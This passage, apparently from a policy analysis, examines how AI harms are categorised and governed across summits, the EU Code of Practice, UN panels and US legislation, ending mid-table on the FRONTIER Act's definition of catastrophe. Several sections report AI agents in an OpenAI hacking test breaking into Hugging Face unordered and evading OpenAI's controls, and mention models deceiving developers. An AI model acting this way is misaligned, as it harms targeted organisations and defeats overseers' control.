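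More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and digital-rights groups, protested in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They said that a small, closed meeting dominated by technology companies was discussing remote dangers and had left out the workers and communities that AI already affected. They were objecting to both the subject and the participants, and the British government had chosen the subject and most of the participants. The government could fairly answer that a two-day meeting needs a subject, but this would not address the objection about who was invited.

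France changed the title from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit when it hosted the Paris meeting in February 2025, with India as co-chair. The final "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" covered access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. About 60 countries and organisations signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain said that the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did too little to address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech. The wider range of topics may have lost the statement some support, but the two governments objected for different reasons, and only Britain's were partly about which harms the text covered.

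India held the next meeting in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. It was the first in the series to be held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). In the preamble to the New Delhi Declaration, participants wrote that "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity" (AI Impact Summit, 2026). CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes voluntary principles under seven headings, which the organisers called Chakras. The themes included wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, training, and secure and trusted systems (Bhavsar, 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*).

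The United States, Britain and China all endorsed this declaration. It was even further from Bletchley's subject than the Paris statement, so broad scope alone does not explain why the United States and Britain refused to sign that statement a year earlier. It probably helped that the declaration was voluntary, dealt with growth and access, and required little of the countries endorsing it.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that the Swiss want to focus on participation by all countries, including developing ones, and on rules that work in practice. Albert Rösti, the minister who announced the dates, also spoke for a coalition of about 40 countries and named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as threats. In August the Swiss government put Fabiola Gianotti, a former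 head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its plans, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face had already happened by then, so pressure to put frontier threats back on the agenda may grow before June.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. These risks must be specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities", and they include dangers to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The definition is too general for a company to know what to test, so the European Commission arranged for a Code of Practice to fill in the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it is a simple way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

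Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the Code. Around 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society could comment on the drafts, and model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

The November 2024 draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Discrimination stayed on the main list in the December draft. In the third draft, in March 2025, the chairs cut the compulsory list to four: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They moved discrimination to a second, optional list of risks for companies to consider.

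The legal case for this change relied on the word "specific". A simple program that scores job applicants can discriminate as badly as the largest language model, so discrimination is arguably not specific to advanced capabilities. The Act also has separate rules for AI in hiring and other sensitive decisions. Developers also had a practical reason to want a short list, since they have to assess every compulsory risk for each model.

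Civil-rights groups answered that the Act's definition names fundamental rights, and that one of its explanatory recitals mentions harmful bias and discrimination. A biased model may also do more damage than a biased hiring program if thousands of firms build products on it. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that a code of practice should not narrow what legislators had agreed. This objection was strong because it concerned who had the authority to choose, so even people who agreed with the choice could accept it.

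The final text of July 2025 was a compromise. It kept the four compulsory risks but also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, considering dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, sexual images made without consent and the concentration of power. A company must therefore consider discrimination but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, whereas it must always assess the risk of cyberattacks.

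Discrimination became less prominent during the drafting, and developers got a shorter list, though not simply their own. Harmful manipulation was still on the compulsory list three months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework. OpenAI signed the Code anyway, but Meta refused.

### Who sits on the expert panels

Some of the same people have shaped several of these lists. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, led one of the working groups that drafted the EU Code, and co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. He is also a prominent supporter of a separate category for frontier threats. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led another of the Code's working groups and is a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report. Some overlap is hard to avoid because expertise on advanced AI is scarce, but it makes agreement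 between these bodies weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected bodies would be.

The report has an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its reviewers include 18 companies and other industry bodies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and 30 groups listed as civil society. These 30 groups include NASSCOM, which represents India's software industry, but no trade unions. But the writers and senior advisers include Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, none of whom thinks governments should focus only on sudden catastrophe.

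In 2026 the team narrowed the report's scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The previous edition also covered bias, privacy, environmental damage and copyright. Bengio attributes the decision to extensive consultation and says a narrower report would complement other work, including the UN panel's. This division of labour is sensible if the panel covers the harms the report left out. The report is still broader than the word "frontier" suggests, with chapters on jobs and human autonomy.

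The UN panel, by contrast, has 40 members, 19 women and 21 men. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, after the UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. No country may have more than two members. Applicants' expertise included child development, public health and human rights as well as machine learning, according to Arab News' *UN chief nominates 40 experts*. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, as co-chairs. When governments created the panel, they left military AI out of its remit, which is a large exclusion.

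Governments also argued over who should influence the UN's AI panel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented developing countries in the negotiations, recalls that those countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed this. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from big technology companies, yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at American ones.

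The panel's first report, in July 2026, covered much of what the other report had dropped. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas, including the economy, the environment, human rights, democracy and child safety. But the panel chose loss of control as the subject of its first thematic brief in September, which is about the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that basic cybersecurity had been overlooked, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

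A dramatic incident pushed one of the panel's many subjects to the front, as Kingdon would expect of a focusing event. The choice is easy to defend, but Oweke points out that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, so the subjects addressed most quickly may also be the least checked.

Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Panel members have to disclose their interests. Such ties are a good reason to check the panel's work carefully, but they do not show that a donor chose the subject. A finding that OpenAI's safety test lacked basic security was also unlikely to benefit OpenAI.

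### News coverage and political money

Many voters will read about AI in the news, though most will never read a safety framework or a UN brief. News coverage of discrimination and toxic content also differed widely between countries. Allaham and colleagues found these harms in 15.5% of Indian articles and 25.9% of Israeli ones. An international body that relied on one country's press would therefore start with a rather different list of harms from one that relied on another's.

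Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from American outlets that a media-rating site classed as right-wing, and in 24.9% of articles from those it classed as left-wing. The right-wing figure comes from only about 460 articles, so the exact gap may not be reliable. The two groups also mostly focused on different victims. Right-wing outlets wrote about Google's Gemini showing the American founders as people of colour, and about chatbots that favoured the left. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that disadvantaged Black and other minority applicants, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Two politicians could therefore agree to put "discrimination" on an official list and still disagree about which cases it covers.

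The study did not test whether coverage changed any law. Lobbyists have more direct access to the people who write laws. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. In Brussels, 77% of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. These figures show who had access to officials but not what they asked for, and companies asked for different things.

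The same is true of campaign money in the 2026 American elections. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz promised to support candidates who opposed what it considered misguided technology rules. In 2025 it joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others in backing Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict state laws on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more AI safeguards. Going by those two sums, the industry put about five times as much money behind lighter regulation as behind more safeguards. That fits what the people interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared. The main contest was over how much regulation there should be, which would affect frontier, everyday and structural harms alike.

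### Whether a political choice can be correct

Domino and Weedon argue that taxonomies "are not neutral", because institutions with incentives build them for a purpose. Abercrombie and colleagues similarly argue that earlier harm taxonomies tend to reflect their creators' goals and biases. The same must be true of their own, which they built around documented, near-term harms. Unions have an interest in listing workplace surveillance, and privacy groups in listing privacy harms. Even MIT's repository reflects choices made in the frameworks it draws on.

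The categories can be right even if the people who chose them benefit. American fire insurers published a model building code in 1905 and stood to profit from it, because fewer fires meant fewer claims. But some buildings were more likely to burn, and anyone could check. Anthropic may similarly benefit if lawmakers believe that only a few careful companies can handle dangerous models. But Britain's AI Security Institute, which sells no models, has measured how well OpenAI's models can attack a network, and Hugging Face had no reason to invent a break-in that embarrassed it. The cyberattack category has therefore survived checks by people who gain nothing from it, which is a much better test than who proposed it.

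This reply works better for the individual entries on a list than for the list as a whole. Even if every danger Microsoft tracks is real, its list could still mislead a government that takes it to be complete. Omissions are harder to check than entries because there is often no claim to test. They may also have an innocent explanation. A safety team can test whether a model writes malicious code, but it can't test a model for the concentration of power, which depends on who owns the model and how many competitors are left.

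A fair way to judge an omission is to ask why it was made. This was possible for discrimination in the EU Code, because the case for moving it relied on a reading of the Act that opponents could examine and dispute. Almost none of the large companies in Saeri and colleagues' study mention the concentration of power, so outsiders have no reasoning to assess. Governments that base their own lists on company frameworks could at least require the companies to explain what they left out.

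## Whether attention to one kind of harm displaces the others

Leaving a harm off one official list does little damage if lawmakers deal with it elsewhere. Critics of the frontier category doubt they will, because they think talk of catastrophe uses up attention that everyday harms need. Swoboda and colleagues quote a 2024 interview in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that the focus on extinction "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". The displacement claim is that attention to one kind of AI harm reduces attention to the others. People usually make it about frontier threats, but a panic over chatbots could in principle displace work on biological weapons.

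### What the claim says

Suppose a legislature holds 20 hearings on AI in one year, 15 of them on everyday harms. The next year, after a famous scientist warns of extinction, it holds 30 hearings, 18 of them on everyday harms. The share on everyday harms has fallen from 75% to 60%, but the number has risen. The warning could still have displaced attention to everyday harms if the legislature would have held 22 hearings on them without it. We can't tell whether this happened from the change in share or number alone, because we also need to know how many hearings on everyday harms there would have been without the warning.

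The claim can also be about individuals or institutions. Someone who reads about extinction might become less worried about biased hiring software, or a parliament, regulator or foundation might give everyday harms less time, staff or money. Either can happen without the other. For example, voters might stay just as worried about scams while the only committee that could act on them spends months on runaway AI.

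### Experiments on individuals

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the displacement claim on individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them in advance. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

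Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms. The earlier figure for capability comes from the first experiment, with 3,000 Americans, and those for likelihood and impact come from the second, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, repeated all three measures.

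| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the earlier experiment | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of these figures, the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, fits the displacement claim. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they corrected for the chance that some would look true by luck. After the correction, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not repeat it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is hard to reconcile with the third experiment. The only change in the table that remained significant was the rise of 0.18, which is in the opposite direction.

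The paper's title goes slightly beyond its evidence. Hoes is more cautious in the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. The participants read five headlines once and rated the harms immediately, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. They also rated each harm separately, so they never had to choose between them. All three experiments took place in the first half of 2024, before the chatbot lawsuits and the break-in at Hugging Face.

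In a second study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) did make people choose. They wanted to know which messages about AI would make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative, so they wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 respondents each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

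Messages about jobs did best on average, and all three messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. If these themes compete for public attention, existential risk seems more likely to lose attention to the others than to take it from them.

However, respondents had to choose one message over three others, so the method can't show whether hearing about extinction makes anyone care less about jobs. They also didn't have to act on the message they picked. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job to political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

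Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in the result. They worry about extinction, and they recommend campaigning on jobs and children to build support for rules that would also reduce that danger. Such a campaign would use everyday harms to draw attention to frontier threats, which is the reverse of displacement. It might only partly succeed, since a legislature that hears mostly about children and chatbots may pass a law that covers nothing else.

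### The argument in steps

Experiments on newspaper readers can test whether attention to one kind of harm displaces others among individuals, but not within institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

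Swoboda and colleagues tried to write the institutional argument out in full. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate and call for self-regulation.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians write bills about future AI.

A further premise is that if talk of existential risk has these four effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows if this premise is true and such talk has all four effects.

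Swoboda and colleagues doubt all four effects, but their evidence about companies is thin. They cite Google's response in 2024, when its image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures. Its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline, so at least one company dealt publicly with a present harm. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. This suggests that OpenAI tried to limit talk about risk of any kind, but it may still have preferred to talk about distant risks in public.

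There is better evidence about politicians, and it shows that a government can deal with several kinds of harm at once. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. He argued that the vetoed bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as disruptive. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as weapons. But these cases don't show how much more either government would have done about bias or fraud if nobody had mentioned extinction.

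Even if politicians write more bills about future AI, everyday harms lose attention only if the total amount of attention is fixed, or nearly so. Swoboda and colleagues reply that it is not always fixed, and that worry about one danger from AI can make people look harder at the others. They concede that there are some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend its effort on cleaning the training data, which could do little to prevent a catastrophe.

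Attention to one kind of harm is most plausibly displaced by attention to another inside a single body with a fixed size and remit. A newspaper can avoid the trade-off by hiring another reporter, and a foundation can increase its budget for AI. But a parliament has a limited number of days before an election, and a research institute with 100 staff can't put them all on two projects full time. Britain's AI Security Institute, which stopped working on bias but continued to work on loss of control, is the obvious candidate, though ministers gave a reason other than a shortage of staff.

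Some remedies also address more than one kind of harm. Outside audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers can all expose a dangerous capability or a biased decision, so work on one harm helps with another unless there are too few qualified auditors to cover both.

Swoboda and colleagues rely for evidence about institutions mainly on a check that Grunewald, an AI governance researcher, made in 2023, when warnings of extinction first became prominent. Grunewald found that web searches for AI ethics and related harms had grown or held steady since the warnings, and that funders still supported organisations working on those harms. In August 2023, for instance, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021.

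These figures make a collapse in support very unlikely, at least in the first months. They are weaker evidence against a smaller or slower effect. ChatGPT had made every question about AI more popular, so searches for AI ethics might have grown even more without the warnings. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so some of the funding was probably already being arranged before the warnings appeared. Grunewald was closer to the people worried about catastrophe, though he described each piece of evidence as weak on its own.

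After Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, said that he had been wrong about distraction and that he did not think the institutional version of the argument had been borne out either. He thought safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work, starting with Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. His view carries some weight because he has little sympathy for most policies aimed at superintelligence.

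### What governments write about

A more direct way to study institutions is to look at what they produce. AGORA, an archive kept by CSET, collects laws, bills, standards and other official documents about AI. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares each of 684 U.S. federal documents from AGORA with the 24 risks in MIT's repository. The documents' last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

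A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the documents. A document scored 1 for a risk it did not mention, 2 for a brief mention without specific measures, and 3 for clear measures, usually a paragraph or more. To count as covering a risk, a document had to discuss the risk itself. For example, a bill that set up an oversight board did not count as covering failures of governance unless it described how oversight might fail. The table shows results for 11 of the risks, grouped by the three kinds of harm, a grouping that Hung and colleagues do not use.

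| Kind of harm | Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with clear measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Frontier | Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 | 48 |
| Frontier | AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Everyday | Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Everyday | Fraud and scams | 160 | 62 |
| Everyday | Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Everyday | Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
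| Structural | Competition between developers or states | 251 | 41 |
| Structural | Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Structural | Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Structural | Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

Security weaknesses in AI systems are the most widely mentioned risk, appearing in 332 documents, but they do not belong to any single kind of harm. The counts for other risks do not fit the displacement claim. Federal officials and legislators wrote about privacy and fraud more often than about weapons, and they mentioned AI that pursues its own goals, the classic extinction scenario, exactly as often as environmental harm.

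Most structural risks get the weakest coverage. Only one document in six years set out clear measures against the concentration of power. Competition is the exception, with 251 mentions, but fewer than a fifth of those documents set out clear measures to address it. Hung and colleagues suggest that coverage is thin where a harm is indirect or cumulative, where nobody is clearly responsible, or where the politics are difficult. That would explain the neglect of structural harms even if attention to frontier threats played no part.

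The ratings are only approximate. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on just six documents before Claude rated the rest. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, an earlier version of the project, warned that the model had misunderstood "governance failure", so that category's high rank, with 267 mentions, is best ignored. MIT AI Risk Initiative also acknowledges that the model tends to record coverage wherever a document uses the language of governance. In the appendix to Hung and colleagues' paper, the definitions of fraud and weapons are swapped. This is probably a slip in preparing the paper, but if the model used the swapped definitions, those two rows of the table should change places.

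Hung and colleagues also pool six years of federal documents, so their results can't show change over time. Testing for displacement would require sorting the documents by date and checking whether coverage of discrimination fell as coverage of weapons rose. Even then, a minor bill would count as much as a major executive order, and AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, such as older anti-discrimination laws.

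State legislatures pass far more AI laws than Congress. According to the Institute for Law & AI, they introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 144 new laws, 67 of them on deepfakes. Only 28 of the 144 imposed duties on private companies, mostly in particular industries. The total includes California's and New York's frontier laws.

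Everyday harms accounted for more state bills than frontier harms did. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025) classified 210 bills that affected industry, with 2.9% under frontier or foundation models, 5.4% under AI safety, 9.6% under employment and 11.7% under high-risk automated decisions. But counting bills exaggerates the difference in importance, since California's single frontier law may affect the world's largest AI companies more than a dozen laws on campaign deepfakes do.

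The pace of state AI lawmaking hardly changed in 2026 as frontier threats became more prominent. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Data-centre laws, which it counts separately, rose from 27 to 28. Chatbots became the leading subject. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from a group that lobbies for startups, reports close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, of which at least a dozen became law. The slight fall in the total could have many causes, including the Trump administration's efforts to limit state laws. Most of the year's alarming news about frontier models came after 1 July, too late to affect that total.

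### September 2026 in Washington and California

September 2026 comes closer to a test, because warnings of extinction dominated the news while governments were considering bills of every kind. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Reuters report *‘AI could kill all humans’* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) takes its title from a post by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist who said that Coxon was right. More members of Congress responded than after earlier warnings, including some who seldom take part in debates about AI. Most were Democrats, but the Republican Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session.

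Congress still passed no safety law. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. President Trump called the warnings a hoax. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits instead.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) explains why Congress was unlikely to pass an AI law before the November elections. The speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, thought companies could regulate themselves and feared losing ground to China. Neither party had agreed on a plan, and several bills were competing for support. Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, cited the short session and other priorities. Democrats such as Maria Cantwell opposed overriding state laws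 with a weak federal standard. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their lunch on 15 September.

Meanwhile Newsom was signing bills in California:

- On 9 September he approved laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors.
- A day later he signed 13 bills on children's safety online. One of them, Adam's Law, requires companion chatbots to have crisis procedures, parental controls and outside audits.
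- On 21 September he signed seven bills on the energy and water that data centres use.
- On 30 September he signed 13 more AI bills, including the No Robo Bosses Act, which stops employers from leaving decisions on discipline and dismissal to AI alone.

He also vetoed several bills that unions supported, including one to restrict the replacement of mental health workers with AI.

California's list includes everyday harms despite a month of warnings about extinction. It also includes some structural concerns, such as data centres' demand for water. So the strongest version of the displacement claim, that warnings about extinction automatically push other harms off the agenda, is false.

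A weaker version of the displacement claim could still be true. Newsom could sign only what legislators had already passed, and he signed the first 15 of these bills in the same week that Coxon's resignation made the news. Legislators had therefore chosen the subjects in earlier months, when extinction was less prominent. If the warnings do displace other work, the effect should appear in the bills that legislators introduce and the hearings they schedule in 2027.

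The same delay makes it hard to blame the warnings for what Congress did or failed to do. Several of the federal measures in Hung and colleagues' collection took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days, so three weeks without a law is normal. Congress can also act on an everyday harm when both parties want to. In 2025 it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes when someone reports them.

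Comparing California with the federal government doesn't isolate the effect of the warnings either. Democrats run California, while Republicans controlled Congress and their president opposed regulation. Legislators in both places read the same news, so the warnings can't explain why one government acted and the other did not.

In Washington, though, frontier threats got the attention but did not lead to a law. In Congress that September, at least, efforts to address frontier and everyday harms both made little progress, and party politics explains this better than a shortage of attention does. This doesn't fit the usual displacement claim, which is that catastrophic risks gain attention at the expense of everyday harms.

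The warnings of extinction may have undermined concern about other harms without competing with them for attention. On 19 September Trump blamed the left for rising concern about both AI risk and the construction of data centres. When a politician treats two worries as one partisan cause, people who reject the warnings of extinction may also dismiss a town's complaint about its water supply. Neither the experiments nor the counts of bills were designed to detect this effect.

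A federal law could also displace state protections directly. A bill before Congress in September, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks that address catastrophic risk, and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Some state protections could then lapse because Congress had acted on frontier threats, even if voters and legislators still cared as much about everyday harms. How many lapsed would depend on how courts interpreted "AI development".

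## What a legal definition of catastrophe lets in and keeps out

Lawmakers writing a federal law on frontier AI must define catastrophe. The definition sets which dangers companies must guard against, and it can also determine which state laws lapse. The most detailed proposal in Congress is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

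### The definition, clause by clause

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks, and notify the government of serious safety incidents. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need an outside evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

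Most of these duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". Under the bill, this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm in a single incident. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
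- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition describes a risk, so a company's duties can begin before anyone is hurt. They depend on how much harm a developer could foresee. "More than 50" means at least 51, although the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the figure as "50+", which would include exactly 50. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Injuries and property damage do not appear to be combined, so an attack that seriously injured 45 people and did $900 million of damage would miss both thresholds. The bill's list of definitions leaves out "serious injury" and "single incident", so regulators or courts would have to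 decide what they mean.

Three exclusions narrow the definition. The bill excludes harm from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions. The bill also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military strike that a model helped to plan falls outside the definition regardless of the death toll. Finally, it excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

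The bill defines property as tangible or intangible, which would probably include stolen money and destroyed data. But it excludes any loss in the value of equity (shares in companies).

The same term is part of the test for whether a model is safe enough. Evaluators would judge whether a company's safeguards leave the model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. That comparison can include any benefit, but no harm other than catastrophic risk. A model that drew thousands of users into delusions could still pass, because their suffering would not be counted.

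### Eight cases

The table applies the definition to the five test cases and three invented ones.

| Case | Enough harm? | Single incident? | Listed behaviour? | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide | No | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Hiring tool rejects older applicants | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No, going by the actual damage | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
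| Model helps a novice make a pathogen | Yes, if it could spread widely | Yes | Yes, if the help is not public | Yes |
| Entry-level jobs disappear | No | No | No | No |
| 60 suicides follow 60 separate conversations | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| AI agents' attack seriously injures 49 people | No | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| AI agents' attack causes a $5 billion fall in share prices | No, unless other losses exceed $1 billion | Yes | Yes | Arguable |

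The pathogen case fits best, but the exclusion for public information could still cause trouble. Suppose a model gathers facts from 200 published papers and arranges them into a working method that no one has published. A developer could argue that the papers already contain the information in a "substantially similar form". A regulator could answer that the novice lacked the arrangement. The regulator has the better argument, because a collection of papers doesn't give a novice the same help as a set of instructions.

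The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out a cyberattack that no human had ordered and evaded OpenAI's controls, both of which are on the list. They did far too little damage to reach the threshold. But a developer that runs similar agents after July 2026 can foresee a worse attack, so its next test might carry a catastrophic risk even though the first one caused no catastrophe.

OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in under the bill anyway. A developer must report any "critical safety incident", and loss of control of a frontier model counts as one regardless of the number of victims. Deception of the developer by a model can also count, unless it happens during a test designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so that exception would not obviously have applied. This rule is much better than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, which on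 a plain reading exempts the incident that prompted the Act.

The exclusion of the 60 suicides is the hardest to defend. Sixty deaths exceed the bill's threshold, but 60 conversations on different days look like 60 incidents rather than one. A lawyer for the families might argue that the incident was a single faulty update that weakened the model's safeguards. Even if a court agreed, the model would have to do one of the things the bill lists, and encouraging suicide is not among them. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for urging her boyfriend to kill himself, but manslaughter is not on the bill's list. Murder is on the list, but it normally requires intent or something close to it, and it is unclear how a court would apply that requirement to a chatbot.

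An attack that seriously injures 49 people is two short of the threshold, but a developer would struggle to argue that it could not foreseeably have injured 51. The exact number would matter more in a dispute over what had already happened, such as whether the injuries resulted from a catastrophic risk and had to be reported on that ground.

If the agents attack a payments company that then spends $300 million on repairs while its shares lose $5 billion in value, only the $300 million counts. Excluding share prices makes sense because they can fall on a rumour and recover within a week, and including them would let a market panic turn a minor failure into a legal catastrophe. The exclusion covers only equity, so a court would have to decide whether a fall in the price of a bond or a cryptocurrency is a "loss of property".

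Because the definition requires a single incident, it excludes almost every structural harm, however large. In Kasirzadeh's imagined collapse, the final cyberattack would count, but the years of lost trust and resilience before it would not. An AI company's gradual takeover of a large part of the economy would also fall outside the definition, because no single event would injure anybody.

### From "mass casualties" to 50 people

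Most of this wording comes from California. The table compares the FRONTIER Act with the state laws and the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in autumn 2026.

| Text | Size of harm | What AI must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | "Mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage | Help with weapons of mass destruction; attack critical infrastructure or give precise instructions for an attack; commit serious crimes with limited oversight; cause other harm of comparable gravity | Vetoed in September 2024 |
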